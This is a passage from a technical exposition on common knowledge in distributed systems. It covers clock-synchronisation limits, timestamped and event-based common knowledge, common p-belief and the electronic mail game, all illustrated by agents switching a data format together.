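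If each agent stops work when it learns of a failure, both stop within a second of each other, even if the link then goes dead. They cannot use the link to guarantee that they will switch together if the switch depends on a message getting through.

### When delays have no limit

If every message arrives but may take any length of time, the agents can switch eventually. A switches when it sends its message, and each of the others switches when it reads it.

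If messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, agents cannot guarantee that they will all act within any fixed time window. By Theorem 11 of Halpern and Moses, if φ is not ε-common knowledge at time *t* in a run where no message arrives before *t* + ε, then it is not ε-common knowledge at *t* in any run with the same starting states and clock readings. The proof follows the one for lost messages, except that messages are delayed instead of lost. An agent that acts because of a message would have to know that the others will act within ε of its own action, but the message they need could take longer than ε, however large ε is.

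If the switching task requires the agents to act within a time window and B reads its messages only between jobs, developers have to limit how long B can go without reading them.

### Switching with delays of up to 0.2 seconds

Suppose there are two agents and every message arrives within 0.2 seconds. In the simplest protocol for this case, which Fagin and colleagues give, A acts when it sends the message and B acts when it receives it. In the switching task, A then switches up to 0.2 seconds before B. A service that handles 100 records a second would handle about 20 in that time.

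A can halve the largest possible gap by waiting 0.1 seconds after sending the message before it switches. B still switches between 0 and 0.2 seconds after A sent the message, so they switch at most 0.1 seconds apart. Halpern and Moses mention this improvement for R2 and D2, who reach ε/2-common knowledge ε/2 seconds after R2 sends its message. If delivery takes at least *L* seconds, A has to wait *L* seconds longer.

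Waiting does not remove the gap, and up to 10 records are still at risk. If the agents can pause, they can prevent any damage. Each stops handling records when it sends or receives the message, and starts again in the new format only when it knows that the others have stopped too. A has to pause for 0.2 seconds, because B may not stop until then. B can switch as soon as it receives the message, because A has already stopped. The pause delays at most 20 records, and the service never handles records in both formats at once.

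If there is a third agent, C, the receivers also have to pause. B and C may receive the message up to 0.2 seconds apart, so each has to wait 0.2 seconds for the other to stop. For the same reason, A's 0.1-second wait no longer halves the largest gap.

B can restart at once in the two-agent case because A always stops first. A single ε does not specify this order. Gonczarowski and Moses therefore allow a separate limit for each ordered pair of agents. In the protocol with pauses, B stops at most 0.2 seconds after A, and A stops at most 0 seconds after B, so A cannot stop later than B.

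Their example is a car wash. One robot needs 4 minutes to wash the left side of a car, and another needs 6 minutes to wash the right. A third robot must start drying after both have finished, but no more than 5 minutes after whichever finishes first. The left-hand robot can therefore start at most 3 minutes before the right-hand one and at most 7 minutes after it.

The matching state, timely common knowledge, consists of a separate condition for each agent. An agent's condition is that it knows φ and knows that every other agent's condition holds within the time limit for that pair. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that agents can respond to an event within the required limits exactly when they can attain this state. If each agent acts as soon as its condition holds, no protocol that exchanges the same messages lets any agent act sooner. Each condition includes knowing φ, so no agent acts before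 φ is true. ε-common knowledge alone does not ensure this.

### How small the window can be

For two agents, no protocol can guarantee a gap smaller than the 0.1 seconds that A achieves by waiting. This follows from a limit on synchronising clocks that Jennifer Lundelius and Nancy Lynch established in 1984. Lundelius (1984), in *Synchronizing Clocks in a Distributed System*, proves that if delays vary by *u*, messages cannot synchronise the clocks of *n* agents more closely than

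*u*(1 − 1/*n*).

The limit applies even if no agent fails and every clock runs at exactly the right speed, provided that the initial differences between the clocks are unknown and the delay of any message can fall anywhere in the range.

With two agents and a *u* of 0.2 seconds, the proof compares two runs. In the first, messages from A to B take no time and messages from B to A take 0.2 seconds. In the second, A does everything 0.2 seconds earlier, so messages from A to B take 0.2 seconds and messages from B to A take no time. Neither agent can tell the runs apart, so each adjusts its clock the same way in both. If A's clock ends up *d* seconds ahead of B's in the first run, it ends up *d* + 0.2 seconds ahead in the second. At least one of these differences is 0.1 seconds or more in size. If *d* is −0.1, for example, A's clock is 0.1 seconds behind in the first run and 0.1 seconds ahead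 in the second.

For *n* agents, we start with a run in which messages from lower-numbered to higher-numbered agents have the shortest delay and messages in the other direction have the longest. We then move agent 1 earlier by *u*, then agent 2, and so on. Each move gives another possible run that no agent can distinguish from the first.

Let *g* be the largest difference between clocks that the method allows. Moving agent 1 puts its clock *u* further ahead of agent 2's than in the first run. It may be at most *g* ahead, so agent 2's clock was at least *u* − *g* ahead of agent 1's in the first run. The same holds for each neighbouring pair, so agent *n*'s clock was at least (*n* − 1)(*u* − *g*) ahead of agent 1's. It can't have been more than *g* ahead, so (*n* − 1)(*u* − *g*) is at most *g*, which means that *g* is at least *u*(1 − 1/*n*).

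Lundelius also gives a method that reaches this limit. Each agent sends its clock reading to all the others. Each receiver estimates the sender's current reading by adding the midpoint of the possible delays to the reading it received, and compares the estimate with its own clock. It then adjusts its clock by the average of these differences, counting its difference from itself as zero.

The limit applies to joint switching too. If agents could always switch within a smaller gap, they could each set their clock to zero as they switched, and the clocks would then be closer than the limit allows. With *u* at 0.2 seconds, the smallest gap that agents can guarantee is:

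- 0.2 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.1 seconds for two agents
- 0.2 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.18 seconds for ten agents

Synchronising clocks first would help ten agents only slightly. In the simple protocol, A switches when it sends the message and the others switch when they receive it, which already guarantees that all ten switch within 0.2 seconds of each other. They could reduce this to 0.18 seconds by synchronising their clocks with Lundelius's method, which takes 90 messages, and then switching at an agreed clock reading.

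Real clocks also drift. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Clock Synchronization with Optimal Precision* (2016) points out that the worst-case gap is at least the drift that can build up between exchanges of messages. For example, if two clocks can drift apart by 10 microseconds a second and the agents exchange messages every 1,000 seconds, drift alone can create a gap of 0.01 seconds. Faulty agents widen the gap further. Lundelius describes a method that works despite drift and arbitrary failures of just under a third of the agents, but keeps the clocks only within about 2*u* of one another, or 0.4 seconds in this example.

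Because *u* is the full range of possible delays, a few slow messages can determine the window. *Probabilistic clock synchronization* reports measurements in which 95 per cent of delays were shorter than 5.2 milliseconds, but the longest was 93.17 milliseconds. If delays can be that long, no method can guarantee that two clocks will differ by less than about 44 milliseconds. If every delay were below 5.2 milliseconds, the limit would be less than 2.6 milliseconds. Most of the window is therefore needed only to guarantee that it covers the slowest 5 per cent of messages.

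## Common knowledge tied to clock readings and events

When agents switch on receiving a message, the slowest possible message determines how far apart they may switch. Agents with good clocks can avoid this by agreeing to switch at a later clock reading. A slow message then delays the switch without widening the gap. Halpern and Moses introduced timestamped common knowledge for this kind of joint action. Gonczarowski and Moses later replaced the clock readings with events of any kind, such as sending and receiving a message, and proposed the result as a new definition of common knowledge.

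### Switching at an agreed clock reading

Suppose again that every message arrives within 0.2 seconds and no two agents' clocks differ by more than 0.05 seconds. A sends its message when its clock reads *s*, and includes the instruction "switch when your clock reads *s* + 0.25".

Each agent, including A, switches when its own clock reads *s* + 0.25. The message reaches B when A's clock reads at most *s* + 0.2. B's clock is at most 0.05 seconds ahead of A's, so it then reads at most *s* + 0.25, and B has the message in time to switch. The same is true of every other agent. The clocks all reach *s* + 0.25 within 0.05 seconds of one another, so the agents all switch within that interval.

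A service that handles 100 records a second handles about 5 in that time, compared with 20 when A switches upon sending and the others switch upon receiving. The number of agents makes no difference. The drawback is that A has to wait a quarter of a second.

If five records are still too many, each agent can stop handling records at the agreed reading and restart in the new format 0.05 seconds later by its own clock. By then every other clock has reached the agreed reading, so every other agent has stopped using the old format. Without such clocks, three or more agents each had to pause for 0.2 seconds.

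A can also allow for much slower messages without widening the gap. If a message might take ten seconds, A can name the reading *s* + 10.05 instead. But delays must have a limit, and A must know it. If the message reaches B after the agreed reading, B keeps using the old format until the message arrives, while the others have already switched.

The agents cannot get clocks this close from the same messages, which by Lundelius's bound cannot bring even two clocks closer than 0.1 seconds. The agents need another source of time, such as a satellite receiver on each machine or a separate link with steadier delays.

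### What the agents know at that reading

Halpern and Moses discuss the same arrangement for R2 and D2. Let T be the agreed reading. When its own clock reads T, each agent knows that A sent the message. Each also knows that the others know this when their own clocks read T, and so on. If EᵀΦ means "each agent knows Φ when its own clock reads T", then timestamped common knowledge of Φ, written CᵀΦ, is the greatest solution of

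X = Eᵀ(Φ and X).

Timestamped common knowledge differs from ordinary common knowledge because it counts only what each agent knows when its own clock reads T. When A's clock reads T, A knows that B has the message. But B's clock may be 0.05 seconds behind A's, and B cannot rule out that A's clock is 0.05 seconds behind B's. As far as B can tell, A's clock may read only T − 0.1, which is 0.15 seconds after A sent the message. At that reading, A could not rule out that the message was still on its way, and without the message B could not rule out that A never sent one. These doubts prevent ordinary common knowledge, but timestamped common knowledge excludes them because they concern earlier clock readings.

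What it is worth to the agents depends on their clocks. Theorem 12 of Halpern and Moses covers three cases:

- If all clocks always show the same time, then at T timestamped common knowledge is the same as common knowledge.
- If all clocks are within ε of one another, then at T on any agent's clock it implies ε-common knowledge.
- If every clock reads T at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge.

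The second case follows from the induction rule. Suppose that Φ is timestamped common knowledge and some clock now reads T. Every other clock reads T within ε of now, and when an agent's own clock reads T, the agent knows that it does, that Φ is true and that Φ is timestamped common knowledge. So whenever both conditions hold, everyone knows within ε that they hold and that Φ is true.

In the third case, an agent's clock may never read T if an engineer sets it forward past T or the agent starts up late. A rule to switch at T or any later reading would cover this, although such an agent could still switch late.

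The theorem also extends the earlier impossibility results to timestamped common knowledge. If messages may be lost, communication cannot create eventual common knowledge, so it cannot create timestamped common knowledge among agents whose clocks all reach T. If message delays have no limit, communication cannot create timestamped common knowledge among agents whose clocks stay within a fixed ε of one another.

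Timestamped common knowledge satisfies more of the standard rules than ε-common knowledge does. It fails only the rule that whatever the group knows must be true now, because it describes what the agents know at T and so holds throughout the run, even before A has sent the message. A fact and its denial cannot both be timestamped common knowledge, because an agent would have to know both at the same moment. For the same reason, the agents can combine the facts they know at T and act on what follows.

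### From clock readings to events

T can mark an event instead of a time of day. Halpern and Moses point out that many protocols work in numbered phases, which end at slightly different times on different machines, so T can be "the end of phase 3". T can also be a position in a shared log. Halpern and Moses also note that if agents can set their clocks to T when they learn that a fact is ε-common knowledge, they can attain timestamped common knowledge whenever they can attain ε-common knowledge.

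Gonczarowski and Moses use events instead of clock readings. They assign each agent an event that it can observe in its own history, such as sending a message for A and receiving it for B. The fact that A sent the message is event-based common knowledge if A knows it when sending, B knows it when receiving, each knows at its own event that the other knows it at theirs, and so on without end.

Let E\*Φ mean that every agent's event happens at some time in the run, and that whenever an agent's event happens, that agent knows Φ. Event-based common knowledge of Φ holds when E\*Φ, E\*E\*Φ, E\*E\*E\*Φ and so on all hold. It can also be defined as the greatest solution of X = E\*(Φ and X). These two definitions are always equivalent, but the corresponding definitions of ε-common knowledge can differ. Timestamped common knowledge is the case in which each agent's event is "my clock reads T", provided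 that every clock reaches T.

Common knowledge in this sense is a property of a whole run, not of a single moment in it. A knows that it holds when A sends the message, and B knows when B receives it. If the agents' knowledge never changes, this definition is equivalent to the ordinary one.

The induction rule has its usual form. Suppose that whenever Φ is true, every agent's event happens at some time in the run, and each agent knows Φ whenever its own event happens. Then Φ is event-based common knowledge whenever it is true. For example, let Φ be "A sends the message at some time in this run", and suppose the network delivers every message. A knows Φ when it sends the message, and B is sure to receive the message and knows Φ when it does. One message without a reply is therefore enough for Φ to be event-based common knowledge.

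This works because sending and receiving co-occur: in every run either both happen, possibly at different times, or neither does. Suppose that Φ holds throughout any run in which A sends the message, for example because A sends it only if the backup finished at noon. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that co-occurrence is then necessary and sufficient for Φ to be event-based common knowledge whenever either event happens. If the events co-occur, each agent learns from its own event that both happen in that run, and event-based common knowledge of Φ follows by the induction rule. If they don't, one event happens without the other in some run, and the definition fails there.

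The two events can be far apart in time. In one of their examples, a carrier pigeon takes between seven and eight hours to bring a note from one city to another. If pigeons always arrive, the note is event-based common knowledge between the sender as she releases the pigeon and the receiver as it lands. In another example, taken from a film, a time traveller posts a letter in 1885 for delivery in 1955. The definition still holds even though the sender has been dead for decades when the letter arrives.

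Event-based common knowledge also arises in the slow-reply and slow-message runs described earlier, where nothing new can become common knowledge in the ordinary sense. Suppose each message states the sender's clock reading and repeats the reading in the last message the sender received. A gets B's reply when A's clock reads 3 and immediately sends another message, which reaches B when B's clock reads 4. A at reading 3 and B at reading 4 then have event-based common knowledge that the round trip took three seconds.

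### Generals who need an hour to prepare

Gonczarowski and Moses use a new version of the generals' problem to connect their definition with action. Two generals want to attack a city together at sundown if conditions are right. Each must start preparing at least an hour beforehand. They want to avoid preparing for an attack that never comes, and to avoid attacking alone or in bad conditions. Around noon, one general learns whether conditions will be right and sends an emissary to tell the other. The emissary always arrives, but takes between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, although both can recognise sunrise, noon and sundown.

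The generals cannot have ordinary common knowledge that conditions are right before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare. But the message is event-based common knowledge between the first general when she sends it and the second when he receives it, and both events happen early enough. If the first general prepares when she sends good news and the second prepares when he receives it, neither could do better by changing only their own strategy, so their strategies form an equilibrium.

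The generals can attack together because both see the sun set, just as agents with a shared clock can switch together at an agreed reading. Since sundown sets the time, the generals need the message only to decide whether to attack.

Gonczarowski and Moses concede that nobody needs a theory of knowledge to find this equilibrium. Their theorem covers a family of games in which the equilibrium is harder to find. The games last 100 periods, and the two players have different deadlines for launching an attack. If neither launches, both get nothing. If both launch in time and conditions are right, both gain. If either launches and the attack fails, the loss is infinite.

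At every step, each player sends the other everything it has learned. Each launches at the first moment when, for some pair of events, its own event is happening and it is event-based common knowledge both that conditions are right and that both events happen before their players' deadlines. The theorem is that these strategies form an equilibrium and never lead to a failed attack. They also do at least as well, in every possible situation, as any others that never do.

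In one of these games, the first player's messages take 50 or 51 periods, but that player has to launch by period 49, so it must commit before the second player can have heard anything. The attack still succeeds whenever conditions are right, because the second player's deadline is period 99. In another game, the first player's messages may take from 1 to 100 periods, so it has to wait for confirmation that its message arrived in time. The theorem gives the same condition for both games.

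The argument that event-based common knowledge is necessary uses the two launches as the events. If the players' strategies never lead to a failed attack, neither player launches without the other, so the events co-occur. Whenever one happens, conditions are right and both players meet their deadlines. By the result on co-occurrence, these facts are event-based common knowledge. The theorem therefore shows what successful players must know, but not which events they should use. It also depends on the infinite loss. For finite losses, Gonczarowski and Moses state a similar result that uses common *p*-belief tied to events.

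### Distance in time and lost messages

Event-based common knowledge does not by itself limit how far apart in time the agents act. If every agent in the switching task can read and write both formats, each can switch at its own event. But if the agents have to switch within five seconds of one another, event-based common knowledge of A's message is not enough, because the message might travel as slowly as the pigeon. The agents can also have event-based common knowledge of a time limit, but only if the network guarantees one. For example, if every message arrives within five seconds, then it is event-based common knowledge that B receives this one within five seconds of A's sending it.

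The fact must also be true at every agent's event. For example, "traffic is low" must be true both when A sends the message and when B receives it. If traffic may rise in between, A cannot know when it sends that B will know on receipt that traffic is low. As before, A can solve this by reporting that traffic was low at noon.

Guaranteed delivery is harder to do without. If the network may lose A's message, sending and receiving do not co-occur. Choosing a different pair of events does not help, because the definitions imply that a fact is event-based common knowledge for some choice of events exactly when it is eventual common knowledge.

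If Φ is event-based common knowledge, it is also eventual common knowledge. Each agent knows Φ at its own event and knows then that Φ is event-based common knowledge, and eventual common knowledge requires only that every agent know both things at some time in the run. Conversely, suppose Φ is eventual common knowledge, and let each agent's event be "I know Φ, and I know that it is eventual common knowledge". By the equation for eventual common knowledge, each of these events happens at some time in the run. Whenever one happens, the agent knows both things, so by the induction rule Φ is event-based common knowledge for these events.

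Halpern and Moses's Theorem 9 therefore applies, so messages that may be lost cannot create event-based common knowledge, whichever events the agents use. It does not arise, for example, in Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, in which two computers acknowledge each other's messages over a link that may lose any of them. Gonczarowski and Moses do not regard this as a defect. They argue that a state that holds in that game should not be called common knowledge, because familiar consequences of common knowledge also fail there.

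### Belief at the moment of acting

In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) independently developed a similar idea, but presented it as a weaker variant of common belief. In their example, General Y finds an enemy camp that she cannot defeat alone. She sets traps to block the enemy's retreat, leaves a soldier to tell General Z about them, and moves on. At 11:30 the next morning, a false report convinces her that the enemy has captured Z. At noon, Z arrives, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

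The two generals defeated the enemy together, but they never had common belief in the plan. Before noon Z did not know that the enemy was there, and from 11:30 Y thought that Z would never come. They succeeded because each held the right beliefs when acting. A fact is action-stamped common belief if every agent, whenever it acts as part of the group's plan, believes the fact, believes that every agent believes it whenever that agent acts, and so on. The members of the group may change, and an agent may act several times, as Y does in a second version of the story where she lays traps in two places.

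Friedenberg and Halpern argue that a machine with the wrong theory of teamwork could refuse useful work. Suppose rescuers enter a collapsed building and secure it so that a robot can remove the roof. Securing it makes leaving more dangerous until the robot has finished. The rescuers expect the robot in two or three hours, but it arrives after nearly eight and cannot rule out that they have given up on it. If the robot needs common belief before it will act, it does nothing, and everyone waits a week for heavier machinery. If it needs only action-stamped common belief, it can start at once, because the rescuers believed in the plan when they did their part.

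They also prove that a fact is action-stamped common belief throughout if and only if every agent, in every run, believes it whenever it acts. To show that these beliefs are sufficient, they consider any point reachable by a chain of beliefs, where each step goes from a moment when some agent is acting to a point that this agent then considers possible. The agent at the last step believes the fact, so the fact is true at the point where the chain ends. The converse holds because the first level of the definition already requires every agent to believe the fact whenever it acts. Action-stamped common belief is therefore easy to reach, but it guarantees less than event-based common knowledge, because the beliefs can be false and the condition concerns agents only if and when they act.

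Gonczarowski and Moses point out that action-stamped common belief holds in the electronic mail game. In the switching task, suppose A switches when it sends its message over an unreliable network, and B switches if the message arrives. Whenever either agent switches, it believes that conditions are right, so they have action-stamped common belief. They have it even in a run where the network loses the message and B never switches. Even if A must also believe that B will switch, that belief can be wrong. Event-based common knowledge excludes both cases because it requires every agent's event to happen and every agent's knowledge to be true.

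### A separate deadline for each pair

Timely common knowledge, which Gonczarowski and Moses had defined in 2013, includes the limits on timing that event-based common knowledge leaves out. As described earlier, it gives each agent its own condition. In the two-agent protocol with pauses, where B stops handling records up to 0.2 seconds after A, the equations for these conditions are:

- X_A = A knows that Φ is true and that X_B holds at some time no later than 0.2 seconds from now
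- X_B = B knows that Φ is true and that X_A holds now or held earlier

Timely common knowledge is the greatest pair of conditions that solves both.

A limit can also be negative, which forces one agent to act some time after another. In the car wash described earlier, the right-hand robot needs 6 minutes, so the dryer's limit for it is −6. When the dryer starts, it must know that the right-hand robot started at least 6 minutes ago. Its limit for the left-hand robot, which needs 4 minutes, is −4.

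Suppose each robot independently notices a car within 2 minutes of its arrival. The right-hand robot can start as soon as it notices the car, the left-hand one 2 minutes after it does, and the dryer 8 minutes after it does. Each side is finished between 6 and 8 minutes after the car arrives, and drying starts between 8 and 10 minutes after. The dryer therefore never starts before the washing ends, and it starts at most 4 minutes after the first side is finished, within the 5 minutes allowed. The robots exchange no messages, and the car's arrival need not become common knowledge.

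With no limit for any pair, the task reduces to eventual coordination. If every pair has the same limit ε and each agent acts at most once in a run, the task is exactly ε-coordination. Timely common knowledge is therefore better suited to tasks with deadlines, and event-based common knowledge to tasks where the agents only need to be sure that everyone will act.

### A repair or a new name

Gonczarowski and Moses say their definition resolves a four-decade-old paradox. They regard simultaneity as "somewhat of a red herring" that entered the ordinary definition of common knowledge by accident when researchers extended it from fixed situations to changing ones. For instance, two people who meet at a café surely have common knowledge that they have met, but under the ordinary definition they do not if one notices the other a moment earlier.

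Gonczarowski and Moses's best evidence is that event-based common knowledge preserves an important consequence of common knowledge. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates of some event's probability are common knowledge, then the estimates are equal. No finite level of "everyone knows" guarantees this. Gonczarowski and Moses prove the same result for event-based common knowledge, if each agent's event happens at most once in a run and the estimates concern something that does not change during the run. The second condition is necessary. If A writes a message on a rainy Monday and B reads it on a dry Tuesday, A can be certain that it is raining "today" and B certain that it is not, and both estimates can be event-based common knowledge.

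Event-based common knowledge is arguably just a new name for an older state, because it does not make any task possible on a network where that task was impossible before. Event-based common knowledge for some choice of events is the same as eventual common knowledge, which Halpern and Moses had already defined as a weaker state than common knowledge. Co-occurrence is likewise the same condition as eventual coordination. Naming the events is still an improvement, because each agent then knows when to act and can know facts about those events, such as whether they meet a deadline.

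*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) keeps the ordinary definition. It accepts some arguments against common knowledge among ordinary people and maintains that ideally rational people can have it. However, perfect reasoning does not remove uncertainty about timing. The agents in Halpern and Moses's theorems already know everything that follows from their histories, and they still face this uncertainty.

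*Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (Bozdag and Roy, 2025) distinguishes common knowledge from the everyday idea that something is public. It discusses an example of Lederman's in which two players see a toy boat with a 100-centimetre mast, then one with a 300-centimetre mast. It seems public that the second mast is taller. But each player judges heights only to within some margin, and cannot rule out that the second mast looks slightly shorter to the other. A long enough chain of such doubts reaches 100 centimetres, much as small clock differences lead back to a time before A sent its message.

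Bozdag and Roy answer with David Lewis's original account. The players' open view of the stage and of each other gives each player a reason to believe that the mast is taller, a reason to believe that the other has such a reason, and so on. A player can have a reason to believe something without ruling out the opposite, so the chain of doubts does not remove these reasons. This account may well explain why people treat the fact as public. It is less useful to agents that must avoid a failed switch, because an agent can have good reason to believe that the others will switch and still be wrong.

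Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure how close two people are to common knowledge. Their delta and epsilon are both proportions of probability, not lengths of time. They prove that if two people are close to having common knowledge of their estimates, the estimates cannot differ by much. Aumann's result therefore still holds when there are small doubts, as well as when there are differences in timing, so the fact that it holds for a state is not enough to show that the state counts as common knowledge.

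Whether event-based common knowledge can replace ordinary common knowledge depends on why a task seemed to need the ordinary kind. For contracts, plans and agreements, the parties usually need to be sure that everyone will take part, and the simultaneity that the ordinary definition requires serves no purpose, so event-based common knowledge is enough. Fagin and colleagues showed that agents that must switch at the same instant do need ordinary common knowledge.

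## Common p-belief and messages that may be lost

When messages may be lost, agents cannot guarantee that they will switch together, but they may still be able to do so with high probability. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, studied common *p*-belief, which is defined like common knowledge except that agents only have to give a fact a probability of at least *p*, rather than know it.

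Lost messages and uncertain timing cause different problems, so suppose for now that every message either arrives at once or never arrives.

### Belief with probability p

An agent *p*-believes a fact if the fact has probability at least *p* given the agent's history. All the agents calculate these probabilities from the same distribution over possible runs. Eᵖφ means that everyone *p*-believes φ. A fact φ is common *p*-belief, written Cᵖφ, when Eᵖφ, EᵖEᵖφ, EᵖEᵖEᵖφ and so on all hold.

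Unlike common knowledge, common *p*-belief can be false. Suppose A and B know that backups succeed 99 per cent of the time and have no other information about tonight's backup. It is then common 0.99-belief that the backup has succeeded, even if it has failed.

Monderer and Samet found a way to establish common *p*-belief without checking infinitely many levels of belief. An event is *p*-evident if everyone *p*-believes it whenever it happens. They proved that φ is common *p*-belief at a point if and only if some *p*-evident event is happening there and everyone *p*-believes φ whenever that event happens.

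Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, prove a more general version in two halves. The first half works like the induction rule. Suppose F is a *p*-evident event that implies Eᵖφ. Whenever F happens, everyone *p*-believes F, and therefore *p*-believes Eᵖφ. So F implies EᵖEᵖφ, and repeating this step gives every later level.

For the other half, let F be the event that every level on the list holds. An agent is always certain of its own beliefs, so it cannot *p*-believe that everyone *p*-believes φ unless it *p*-believes φ itself. Each level therefore implies the one before it. When F happens, an agent gives each level a probability of at least *p*. Because the levels are nested, the probability it gives F is the limit of these probabilities, so it is also at least *p*, which makes F *p*-evident.

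As an equation, Cᵖφ is the greatest solution of

X = Eᵖφ and EᵖX.

The equations for the other states had "φ and X" inside a single operator. That would be a stronger condition here, because an agent can assign probability 0.99 to φ and 0.99 to X but only 0.98 to both together. Morris (1999) notes in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that common *p*-belief always implies the stronger condition with 2*p* − 1 in place of *p*, so the difference is small when *p* is near 1.

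### When it pays to switch

How large *p* has to be depends on how much agents lose by being out of step. Suppose each agent loses *c* per second while it is in the new format, including the loss from repairing any damaged records. It gains *k* per second while all the agents are in the new format, where *k* is greater than *c*. An agent in the old format loses and gains nothing. If conditions are wrong, agents gain nothing from the new format, so A, which monitors conditions, never switches.

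Suppose an agent assigns probability *x* to all the others having switched. If it switches, it expects to gain *xk* − *c* per second, so it should switch only if *x* is at least *c*/*k*. If *c* is 6 and *k* is 10, *x* must be at least 0.6.

Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996) applies the same rule to the generals. Each general gains 1 from a successful attack and loses M from a failed one, so he attacks only if he thinks the probability that the other will attack is at least M/(M + 1). If M is 99, he must be at least 99 per cent sure that the other will attack.

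These payoffs relax the original task, in which a single damaged record counted as failure. As the loss from a damaged record grows relative to the gain from switching together, *c*/*k* approaches 1, and eventually no realistic link is reliable enough.

"Never switch" is always an equilibrium, because no agent gains by switching alone. For another equilibrium, let *p* be *c*/*k*, and let each agent switch when it *p*-believes that it is common *p*-belief that conditions are right. Whenever it is common *p*-belief that conditions are right, every agent *p*-believes that it is, so every agent switches. An agent that switches under this rule therefore gives a probability of at least *p* to all the others switching, which makes switching worthwhile.

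Morris proves that two agents cannot do better than this in equilibrium. Each agent switches only if it *p*-believes that the other switches, so it must also *p*-believe that the other *p*-believes that it switches, and so on. An agent therefore never switches unless it *p*-believes that there is common *p*-belief.

### What "approximately" means in the general theorem

Monderer and Samet's best-known result extends this to other joint tasks. Suppose a game has finitely many agents and actions, and a strict equilibrium, meaning one where any agent that changed its action alone would do worse. Each agent can therefore tolerate a little doubt about the others. There is some *p* below 1 such that each agent still does best to play its part if it gives a probability of at least *p* to all the others playing theirs.

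Now suppose the agents are unsure of the payoffs. Oyama (2018), in *Review on Common Beliefs*, gives a precise form of the theorem that implies the following. For any tolerance η above zero, if the probability is at least 1 − η that the original payoffs are common *p*-belief, then the uncertain game has an equilibrium in which, with probability at least 1 − η, every agent acts exactly as in the original equilibrium. In the remaining cases, which have a total probability of at most η, the agents may do anything.

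*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) proves this by first considering a restricted game. Every agent that *p*-believes that the payoffs are common *p*-belief must play its part in the original equilibrium, and the other agents choose freely. This restricted game has an equilibrium, in which each forced agent assigns a probability of at least *p* to all the others playing their parts. It would therefore have chosen the same action freely, so the equilibrium is also one of the unrestricted game.

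The theorem requires a finite number of actions. Morris and Shin show this with two generals who want to meet on a long street. They prefer the open-air bar at one end if the weather is dry and the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One general sees the weather. The other has a forecast that is right, say, 99 per cent of the time, so the weather is common 0.99-belief whenever the forecast is right. Each general can stand anywhere on the street and wants above all to be close to the other.

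Each general does best to stand at the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by their probabilities. The distance between his dry-weather and wet-weather spots is therefore only 0.98 times the distance between the other general's two spots. The same is true in reverse, so both distances must be zero. The generals can only meet at a fixed spot, whatever the weather, and only a perfect forecast would change this. If they had to choose between the bar and the restaurant, they could follow the weather and would usually meet. The switching task is like this second version because it has only two formats.

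### One message without a reply

Suppose two agents, A and B, communicate over a network that loses each message independently with probability 1 per cent. Conditions are right half the time. When they are, A sends B one message and switches. B switches if the message arrives, but never replies. The agents have no other way to learn about each other.

| Situation | Probability | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
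| Conditions are wrong | 0.5 | Stays | Stays |
| Conditions are right, message lost | 0.005 | Switches | Stays |
| Conditions are right, message arrives | 0.495 | Switches | Switches |

When the message arrives, both agents are certain that conditions are right. B is also certain that A has switched, and A assigns probability 0.99 to the message having arrived. The event "A's message arrived" is therefore 0.99-evident, and whenever it occurs, the agents have common 0.99-belief that conditions are right.

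These rules are an equilibrium if *c*/*k* is between about 0.01 and 0.99. A is willing to switch because it is 99 per cent sure that B will too. If B receives nothing, it assigns a probability of 0.005/0.505, or about 0.01, to A having switched, so it stays. With *c* at 6 and *k* at 10, A expects to gain 3.9 per second when conditions are right, compared with 4 if messages always arrived.

So one message is enough for an almost perfect switch, although it doesn't create common knowledge. If the message is lost, A stays in the new format alone and never learns that the message was lost.

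Larger groups need more reliable messages. If A sends a separate message to each of nine other agents, it can be only about 91 per cent (0.99⁹) sure that all nine messages arrived. With 99 other agents, the figure is about 37 per cent. Some tasks are easier because each agent only has to match the agents it works with directly. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (2026) defines a version of common *p*-belief for such networks, called network *q*-belief, with a similar fixed-point form.

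### Unlimited acknowledgements

Confirming the message can prevent the agents from switching at all, as in Rubinstein's electronic mail game. If conditions are right, A's machine sends a message. If it arrives, B's machine automatically acknowledges it, A's machine acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until the network loses one. With a loss rate of 1 per cent, an average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost. Each agent then sees how many messages its own machine has sent and decides whether to switch.

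Consider an agent whose last message has had no reply. Either the network lost that message, which had a probability of 0.01, or the message arrived and the network lost the reply, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01. The agent therefore gives its last message a probability of

0.99/(1 + 0.99) = 0.99/1.99, or about 0.497,

of having arrived. This is the same however many messages have already arrived, and making the network more reliable only brings it closer to one half.

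Suppose *c*/*k* is 0.6. We can now work out what each agent does, starting from the case where conditions are wrong:

1. If conditions are wrong, A stays.
2. If B receives nothing, either conditions are wrong or the network lost A's first message. B gives a probability of only about 0.01 to conditions being right, so B stays.
3. If A has sent one message and had no reply, it gives a probability of 0.497 to B having received it. If B did not receive it, B stays. So A thinks B switches with a probability of at most 0.497, and A stays.
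4. If B has received one message and had no reply to its acknowledgement, it gives a probability of 0.497 to A having received the acknowledgement. If A did not receive it, A stays, so B stays too.

The same reasoning applies after every further message, so neither agent ever switches. This argument holds for any *c*/*k* above 0.497, as long as conditions are wrong at least 1 per cent of the time. If they are wrong less often, step 2 can fail, because B may be confident enough to switch without hearing anything.

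This conclusion is stronger than the one about the two generals, who accept no risk of attacking alone. Here, an agent would switch if it were only 60 per cent sure that the other would, and dozens of messages arrive in a typical run. With the same payoffs and the same network, the agents nearly always switch if A sends one message and B doesn't reply.

The two protocols differ in the common *p*-belief they create. With acknowledgements, both agents 0.6-believe that conditions are right once one message has arrived. A second message must arrive before they both 0.6-believe that they both 0.6-believe this, and each further level takes another message. The messages eventually stop in every run, so some level always fails and the agents never reach common 0.6-belief.

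Extra information can therefore make it harder to coordinate. In the one-message protocol, B never replies, so A learns nothing from silence. With acknowledgements, silence is a sign that a message was lost, and one of the agents always ends up waiting for a reply that does not come.

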